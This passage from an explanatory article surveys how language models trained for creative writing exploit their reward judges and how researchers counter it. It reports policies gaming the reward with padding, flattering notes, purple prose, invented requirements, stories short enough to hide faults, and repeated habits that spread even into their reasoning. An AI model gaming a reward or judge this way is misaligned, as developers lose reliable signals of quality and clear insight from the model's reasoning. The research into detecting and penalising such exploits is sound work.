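The reference is a text picked at random from the same group. Each of the writing model's texts then gets +1 or −1 depending on how it compares with the reference, and that number is its advantage. Jia and colleagues decided against reusing a good text from an earlier step as the reference because an improving policy would soon surpass it.

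Take the four lighthouse stories again, and suppose the judge ranks them as before, with story 4 and its flattering note on top. The rewards depend on which story the algorithm picks as the reference:

| Reference | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Story 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Story 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Story 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

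Taken literally, the formula gives the reference a reward of −1, since no story can score higher than itself. The program discards a group if too many of its texts get the same reward, which here removes only the last row. In the team's groups of 16, too many means 13 or more.

This design could reward padding less for two reasons. First, the size of a win doesn't matter. In a group of 16, a single text that the judge greatly overrates can have an advantage of up to 3.9 under the standard GRPO formula, but at most 1 under this design. Second, the judge sees both texts. If story 3 is as good as story 4 without the note, a judge that reads them together may notice that the note adds nothing.

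Neither reason helps if the judge favors the note even in a direct comparison, as in the table, where story 4 beats every other story. Small biases can also matter more than before, since a story that leads by a tenth of a point because of an extra paragraph earns the same +1 as one that is far better. When a group's stories are about equally good, a slight bias toward length can decide which ones training reinforces. One policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a pairwise judge learned to invent extra requirements and then meet them.

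Jia and colleagues' judge matched the human label on 57.5% of 1,036 pairs of cultural and creative texts, compared with 64.7% for their conventional reward model, which was trained on much more data. The policy trained on the judge's verdicts still wrote much shorter self-justifications and avoided the gibberish that appeared with the reward model. The two runs also used different algorithms, so the improvement could come from the judge, the +1 and −1 rewards, or both.

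*Rewarding Creativity*, another Alibaba project, reused the random reference but trained a different judge for it. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning for these pairs, and the team kept about 1,400 on which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which continuation came first. The team trained the judge to imitate that reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to train it on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several leading models agreed.

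On 500 test pairs, these judges agreed with the screenwriters as follows:

| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The project's reasoning judge | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Conventional reward model of the same size | 54.1% |

Jia and colleagues found the opposite ranking for their two kinds of judge. However, their conventional reward model did little better than guessing, so it was easy to outperform.

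### Penalising broken constraints

When a prompt asks for a 300-word story, a judge of writing quality may ignore the length. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, AAAI 2026) combines two judges to prevent this. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scores writing quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct turns the prompt into a checklist of limits on length, format and content, and a text passes only if it meets all of them.

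The simplest way to combine the judges is to average the quality score with the result of the constraint check, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. But this can reward a text that breaks a constraint when most of its group does too. Suppose three texts with quality scores of 9, 2 and 2 out of 10 fail the check, and one with a score of 4 passes. Their averages are 0.45, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. The group's mean is 0.34, so the text that scored 9 gets a positive advantage despite failing the check.

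Liao and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from every failing text, and recalculate it for each group so that all of them end up below the mean:

penalty = (n × best failing score + n × gap − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that fail, and the gap is how far below the mean the best failing text must be. In the paper's example, three texts score 8, 8 and 3, one of the texts that scored 8 fails, and the gap is 1, so the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4.

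| Text | Quality score | Check | Adjusted score | Distance from the new mean of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Passes | 8 | +3 |
| 2 | 8 | Fails | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | Passes | 3 | −2 |

Training discourages the well-written text that breaks a constraint, but less than it discourages the weak text that meets every constraint. The result is less sensible if three texts score 8 and fail while one scores 3 and passes. The penalty is then 9, which lowers the failing texts to −1 and puts the weak text three points above the mean. The policy would learn to imitate the text with the lowest quality score. This might be right if the other texts were twice the requested length, but probably not if they only lacked a heading. If every text fails, no penalty can work, so the program discards the group.

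When the team trained Qwen2.5-32B on the quality score alone, its average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. With the penalty, length stayed under control and IFEval rose to 86.7%. Claude Sonnet 4, grading WritingBench, also preferred the result:

| Training reward | WritingBench score out of 10 |
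|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 |
| Quality only | 7.05 |
| Average of the two | 7.13 |
| Quality with the penalty | 7.93 |

The earlier preprint, *RLMR* (2025), includes a case where a doctor must answer a patient's thank-you letter with a set opening and closing. The policy trained on quality alone wrote a warm letter but left out the required opening. The one trained on the average included both phrases but put formulaic text between them. A constraint check can't prevent formulaic text, or padding that stays within the length limit. For example, a 2,000-word story with a needless epilogue would pass a 2,500-word limit.

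### Adding a human story to each group

For POLARIS, Rajendhran and colleagues derived prompts from 1,388 published short stories. At each training step, the policy writes five stories for a prompt, and the original human story joins them as a sixth. Gemini 3 Flash scores all six, but the program calculates the average and the spread from the policy's five stories only. The human story's advantage is

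α × (human story's score − policy's average) / policy's standard deviation

The weight α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the policy's stories score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and the human story scores 70. The standard deviation of the policy's scores is 7.07, so the human story's advantage is 0.4 × 20 / 7.07, or 1.13, compared with 1.41 for the policy's best story.

The human story was included mainly to keep the policy learning once its own stories all had similar scores. It could also limit exploitation by pulling the policy towards prose that nobody wrote to please a model judge. But if exploits raised the policy's average score above the human story's, the human story's advantage would be negative and training would push the policy away from it. That probably didn't happen often, because GPT-5.4 gave human stories an average of 68.7 on the same rubric, compared with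 52.1 for the finished model's stories.

Policies trained towards the rubric's merits exploited the reward by writing purple prose, so the team also added overwrought language to the rubric's list of faults. GPT-5.4's ratings suggest that this wasn't enough. On a 20-point scale where higher means more purple prose, it gave the original model's stories 15.5, POLARIS's 14.5 and its own 6.8.

Stories could also gain an advantage by being very short rather than padded, because the judge had fewer sentences to fault. The team therefore multiplied the reward by the square root of the story's length divided by the target length. A 500-word story with a 2,000-word target keeps half of its reward. As written in the paper, the formula also rewards stories for exceeding the target. With the same target, a 2,600-word story would get 14% more than an equally good 2,000-word one, and the separate length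 penalty would apply only to even longer stories. The policy doesn't seem to have exploited this, since its stories averaged 99% of the requested length for targets of up to 4,000 words.

No training story was longer than 4,000 words, but the team also tested requests for up to 12,000. GPT-5.4 graded the results on the training rubric, where scores can be negative:

| Model | Score, 1,000–4,000 words | Score, 8,000–12,000 words | Share of requested length written, 8,000–12,000 words |
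|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (original model) | 35.1 | −11.8 | 88% |
| POLARIS | 57.4 | 44.1 | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.5 | 24.6 | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.9 | 47.1 | 36% |

Gemma kept its quality on long requests by writing about a third of the requested length. LongWriter-Zero, which Wu and colleagues trained with an explicit length reward, wrote far too much. Its median story was 10,990 words long for requests of 2,000 to 3,000 words. Across all requested lengths, about 58% of the non-blank lines in a typical story were exact copies of earlier lines. However, the model was trained on requests for much longer texts, so the test differed from its training.

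The human stories account for only a small part of POLARIS's improvement. A model trained the same way without them scored 49.7 overall instead of 52.1. The difference was larger for the longest requests, at 37.7 compared with 44.1, but each model was trained only once.

POLARIS's strong result on EQ-Bench's creative prompts calls for caution because the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had also supplied the training reward. In head-to-head comparisons, POLARIS ranked third of 14 models, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Rajendhran and colleagues argue that self-preference can't explain the ranking, because Gemini 3 Flash ranked itself below POLARIS. But a policy that had learned to exploit Gemini 3 Flash would also rank above it. When GPT-5.4 scored stories for these prompts one at a time, both Gemini models scored higher than POLARIS. In later head-to-head comparisons judged by Claude Sonnet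 5, POLARIS ranked second of five, above two larger open models, but neither Gemini model was included.

### Did people confirm the gains?

People compared texts for every design except the ensembles. The table leaves out length correction. In that comparison, eight students read assistant answers of similar length and preferred those from *ODIN*'s policies to those from policies trained with a simple length penalty.

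| Design | Compared with | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues' pairwise judge | Same starting model, conventional reward model | 28 wins, 120 ties, 18 losses |
| *Rewarding Creativity*'s judge | Same training, conventional reward model | 62.7% win rate |
| Liao and colleagues' penalty | Quality score alone | 45.5% wins, the rest ties or losses |
| Liao and colleagues' penalty | Average of quality and check | 33.5% wins, the rest ties or losses |
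| POLARIS | Original 9B model | 67.5% win rate, ties counted as half |
| POLARIS | Qwen3.5-27B | 51.2% win rate, ties counted as half |

The evidence for Jia and colleagues' design is weak. Readers usually saw no difference, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur by chance nearly one time in five. These comparisons also used policies that started from a supervised model, while model judges scored the policies trained directly from the pretrained model.

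*Rewarding Creativity* has the clearest result from human readers, because they compared stories for 300 prompts from two policies that differed only in the judge used to train them. It shows that training with a better judge can produce stories people prefer. It doesn't show that the judge's reasoning caused the improvement, because the other judge was so inaccurate.

The abstract for the Tencent method reports a 72.75% win rate in human comparisons. That equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, so it would be correct only if ties count as half a win and the method never lost to the quality-only policy. The lower figure of 33.5% is more relevant to the penalty itself because the competing policy also had a constraint check.

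In the small but careful POLARIS study, two readers with copy-editing or freelance writing experience rated 60 texts without knowing which model wrote them, spending an average of 8 to 15 minutes on each. The win rate against the original model had a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. POLARIS was about level with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. The readers did not compare POLARIS with the version trained without human stories, so their ratings support the training recipe as a whole but don't show whether the human stories helped.

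The readers also described problems that the automatic scores didn't reflect. Both found some POLARIS stories hard to follow, with contradictory details and too much jargon. The automatic judge gave one ghost story 83 out of 100, including full marks for coherence. One reader gave it 4 out of 5, while the other gave it 1 and wrote that it wasn't scary or even a ghost story.

A text can also score well even when it resembles others written for the same prompt. The automatic judge gave POLARIS's wedding speech 95 out of 100. One reader gave it 5 out of 5 but remarked that the models' speeches were "generic when viewed side by side".

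## Can exploits be penalised as they appear?

A developer who can't predict a policy's exploits can correct the reward during training. Baldo and colleagues built Dynalize to do this, and it produced the list of bad habits from their fiction run. The system keeps the reward model as the main measure of quality and subtracts points for habits that the reward model seems to favour.

### How Dynalize works

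Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 stories from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees each story's reward-model score and whether that score gave the story a positive or negative advantage. It is instructed to look for flaws in the high-scoring stories, since training already discourages the low-scoring ones. Each review can add one penalty to the list, unless the list already covers that flaw.

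A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every story the policy writes against the current list. The reward is then

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The reviews run in the background, so they don't delay training. A penalty comes off the list when a check finds no story that triggers it.

Suppose the policy writes four stories for one prompt. In the fourth, a sceptic converts after a short speech, and an epilogue then restates the theme. Both habits are on the list. (Baldo and colleagues don't divide advantages by the standard deviation.)

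| Story | Reward model's score | Advantage without penalties | Penalties triggered | Reward | Advantage with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 11.0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 11.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 11.4 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 11.6 | +0.1 | 0 | 11.6 | +0.35 |
| 4 | 12.0 | +0.5 | 2 | 11.0 | −0.25 |

Without the penalties, training would reinforce story 4 most. With them, it reinforces story 3 most and discourages story 4.

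A penalty can fail in two ways. If every story in the group has an epilogue, they all lose half a point and the deductions cancel out. Training can't favour leaving out the epilogue until the policy happens to write a story without one. And if an epilogue raises the reward model's score by 0.8, the story still gains 0.3 after a deduction of 0.5.

Dynalize can catch some of the repetition that a judge misses when it reads one story at a time. GLM 5.2 reads stories for many prompts together, and it has to describe each habit so that a judge can recognise it in a single story. But a story that needs its epilogue loses the same half point as one that doesn't.

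### What the penalties did for fiction

Baldo and colleagues trained one policy on the reward model alone and another with Dynalize, for 200 steps each.

| Measure | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Best EQ-Bench score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average EQ-Bench score, steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Final EQ-Bench score | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

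Without penalties, the EQ-Bench score fell 4.1 points from its peak while the reward kept rising. With penalties, the score fell only 1.6 points, from a higher peak. The reward model still scored the stories from the run without penalties 1.26 points higher, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a predicted 78% chance that readers would choose them.

A developer could also have stopped the unpenalised run at its best checkpoint, which scored 58.9. The penalties improved on that score by at most 3.2 points.

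Even that gain is uncertain, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, replacing the Claude judge used for the public leaderboard. Some of the improvement may come from the policy avoiding writing that GLM 5.2 in particular scores low. The decline without penalties is stronger evidence, because GLM 5.2 was not used to train that policy. No people rated the stories, and each policy was trained only once.

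The team did use other judges for its counselling models. Late in training, the policy with penalties scored higher by 0.45 points on a 1-to-6 scale with GLM 5.2 as the judge, 0.46 with Kimi-K3 and 0.64 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Their agreement makes it less likely that the fiction result is specific to GLM 5.2, but counselling replies and stories have different faults.

### Which habits spread

The fiction list grew to 15 penalties. Besides the pseudo-profound dialogue, repeated epilogues and instant conversions, it included:

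- Characters who deliver long philosophical lectures instead of talking.
- Whole societies, built around something like toothpaste or bridge engineering, that exist only to illustrate one emotional lesson.
- Characters whose names change partway through, such as a cereal mascot who is first Toby and then "the Tiger".

The name changes are plain errors, but the invented societies are closer to a matter of taste, since much admired science fiction is allegory.

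By the end of the run without penalties, almost all of the policy's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

Repetition also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before each story, which the reward model never scores. In the run without penalties, the share of this reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Training makes everything that leads up to a high-scoring story more likely, so a phrase in the reasoning can spread even if it doesn't raise the story's score. Mentioning the forum may also have led to higher-scoring stories, because the reward model learned from that forum's votes, but nobody has tested this. Developers sometimes read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, and they would learn less from formulaic reasoning.

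In counselling, penalties reduced the habits but didn't eliminate them. At the end of training without penalties, more than 90% of replies had at least one listed habit, and the average reply had more than four. With penalties, the average was under two. Uncommon habits tended to disappear within a few steps of being listed, while the most common ones persisted at low rates.

### Would a better reward model be enough?

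An alternative is to retrain the reward model on the exploits and start again. Baldo and colleagues tried this in counselling, not fiction. From the rollouts of their earlier run, they picked replies that triggered no penalties and scored in the original reward model's top quarter. They paired each with a penalised reply to the same prompt. This added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so.

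The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before, at 78.6% on test pairs compared with 78.5%. As with the first policy, the benchmark score of a policy trained on it alone rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The team ran Dynalize with the new reward model and found 15 habits, which they describe as mostly different from the original 20. One new habit was ending a conversation with just "Night."

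The two lists overlap more than that description suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both under the same title. Both also include restating the patient's words before asking a question, and lecturing the patient on why something matters. So the retraining may have failed partly because new exploits replaced old ones and partly because some old ones remained. The paper doesn't report how strongly the new reward model still favoured each original habit, a measurement that would help separate the two explanations.

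Another idea was to let the reward model penalise repetition within a conversation. In a second counselling experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones in its context. It could in principle have marked down a counsellor who kept starting with "Okay". The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits appeared. Four replies to one patient wouldn't reveal a habit that recurs across hundreds of conversations.

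### Does the reward have to keep changing?

If a list of penalties works, a developer might save trouble by using the finished list from the start of a new run. Baldo and colleagues didn't test that, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on general writing and role-play in *EvoRS*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric-based reward that GPT-5.4 could revise every five steps. A revision could change the criteria, how they produce points or how the points combine. The system rescored recent texts with each proposed version and kept the current reward if none did better.

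They also compared this with adding criteria during training, an approach taken from the earlier system DR Tulu. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, DR Tulu writes new negative rules when it detects exploits.

| Reward | Writing quality | Exploits in writing | Role-play quality | Exploits in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
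| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Whole reward revised during training | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |
| Final revised reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 5.4% | 60.6 | 7.2% |

The quality scores are averages from three model judges. The exploit rates are per text for writing and per turn for role-play.

The role-play results favour continuing to revise the reward. Using the finished reward from the start eliminated the improvement in quality and left the policy slightly worse than the original model. In writing, the finished reward produced slightly fewer exploits than the evolving one, and all the quality scores were close. Against a fixed rubric tailored to each prompt, the evolving reward did better on 502 of 994 writing tasks and worse on 463. Developers of writing models therefore have less reason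 to expect a large benefit from continued revision.

Adding criteria alone did little. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a story that fails a new criterion but meets nine others of equal weight still gets 90% of the points. A separate deduction, like the one in Dynalize, can lower the score more.

The exploit rates would also miss any exploit that first appeared during training and fitted none of the team's definitions. The definitions cover habits such as inventing statistics and claiming to have met the word count. The team based them on the original model's outputs and set them before comparing the methods, which kept the comparison fair.

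### Removing listed phrases with Antislop

If the problem is a particular phrase, a developer can suppress it directly without changing the reward. Telling the model to avoid clichés doesn't reliably work. Paech and colleagues built two tools that suppress the phrases in their slop fingerprints.

The Antislop Sampler works while the model is writing. A simple ban on tokens blocks too much, because "catatonic" may start with the token "cat", and banning that token also removes every other word that starts with it. The sampler waits until a whole listed phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and chooses again:

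new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which amounts to a complete ban. At s = 0.2, the sampler divides the probability by 100. Suppose a model is about to name a princess and gives "Elara" a probability of 50% and "Nadia" 10%. Elara drops to 0.5%, which is less than a tenth of Nadia's 10%. The sampler ignores any token less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, so it rules Elara out.

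The same setting can allow a listed word when the text requires it. In the team's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "Tapestry" has a probability of 99% while the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.05%. The reduction lowers "Tapestry" to 0.99%, which is still about 20 times the probability of "Mural", so the word stays.

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase from Gemma 3 12B's stories, with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, and a model judge rated the writing slightly better than before. In a separate test, it also removed every "It's not X, it's Y" construction. Banning tokens instead reduced the quality score from about 68 to 28 out of 100 with the longest list. The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation, because it may have to go back hundreds of times in one text. Generation was about three times slower with 1,000 patterns and 25 times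 slower with 8,000.

The second tool, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), trains the change into the model's weights, so the model can then write at normal speed. Each time the sampler backtracks, it produces a training example. In one example, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected next token is "Elara", and the alternatives are Madelyne, Nadia, Freya and Isolde.

Training raises each alternative's score relative to the rejected token's until the alternative leads by a set margin. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens.

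In one test, FTPO with these restraints removed 85% of listed phrases and left the quality score at about 68. Without the margin, it removed 98%, but quality fell to 20 and the output degenerated into single repeated words.

Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma on the same examples with DPO.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
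|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more phrases than DPO and did far less damage, though the model with the shorter list lost almost four points on long stories. FTPO removed 89% of the listed phrases from Mistral Small but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B, which was easier to damage and needed gentler training.

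GPT-5 scored writing quality with a rubric that mostly covers spelling, formatting, coherence and repetition, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the long stories. The scores are good evidence that FTPO didn't break the model, but weaker evidence that readers would enjoy the stories more, since no people rated them.

Neither tool changes the judge. If a developer used FTPO and then resumed reinforcement learning with a judge that still rewarded the phrase, training could bring it back.

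### Fixes that come late

Dynalize and Antislop can act only on habits that have already appeared. *RubricArmor* makes this objection to all rubrics that change during training, and Baldo and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation of their method. In counselling, replies starting with "Okay" spread just as fast with Dynalize as without it until a penalty covered them explicitly. Dynalize added the penalty that mentions "Okay, so" only at step 47, after the policy had written about 24,000 replies. OpenAI acted even later, filtering mentions of goblins from its data only after GPT-5.5 had started training.

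Part of the delay comes from sampling. Dynalize accepts a habit only if GLM 5.2 finds it in stories for at least two of the 16 prompts. If 5% of stories have the habit, one review has about a 47% chance of including enough examples, and the chance that at least one of four reviews does is 92%. If only 1% of stories have it, the chance for one review is about 4%. These are best-case figures because they assume that GLM 5.2 recognises the habit every time and that no other habit takes the only place on the list.

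Habits can also return. The fiction run added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, dropped it, and added it again at step 45 with a new description. Keeping old penalties would prevent such gaps but give the judge more to check in every story.

Suppressing one habit can also lead to another. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* found that Antislop training reduced name repetition in Gemma 3 27B. The chance that two random characters shared a name was 4.4%, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary version. But Flora replaced Elara, formerly the second most common name, in the top three. When also told to avoid its 20 most common names, the trained version called 51 characters Fitzwilliam, more than had shared any one name before that instruction.

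The fine-tuned version also repeated its English sentence openings about half as much, but it used its most common Spanish opening as often as before. A list of English phrases may therefore have no effect on a model's writing in other languages.

No one has yet tested whether phrases have substitutes in the same way. The name study predicts that banning "shimmer" would produce more "glimmer", but leaves that experiment to future work. Paech and colleagues' software allows for substitutes by profiling the model again after the first bans. According to a comment in its settings, extra rounds catch slop that emerges later. Their published reductions count only the phrases on the list, so they would be the same whether the model replaced "shimmer" with a dozen different words or with "glimmer" every time.
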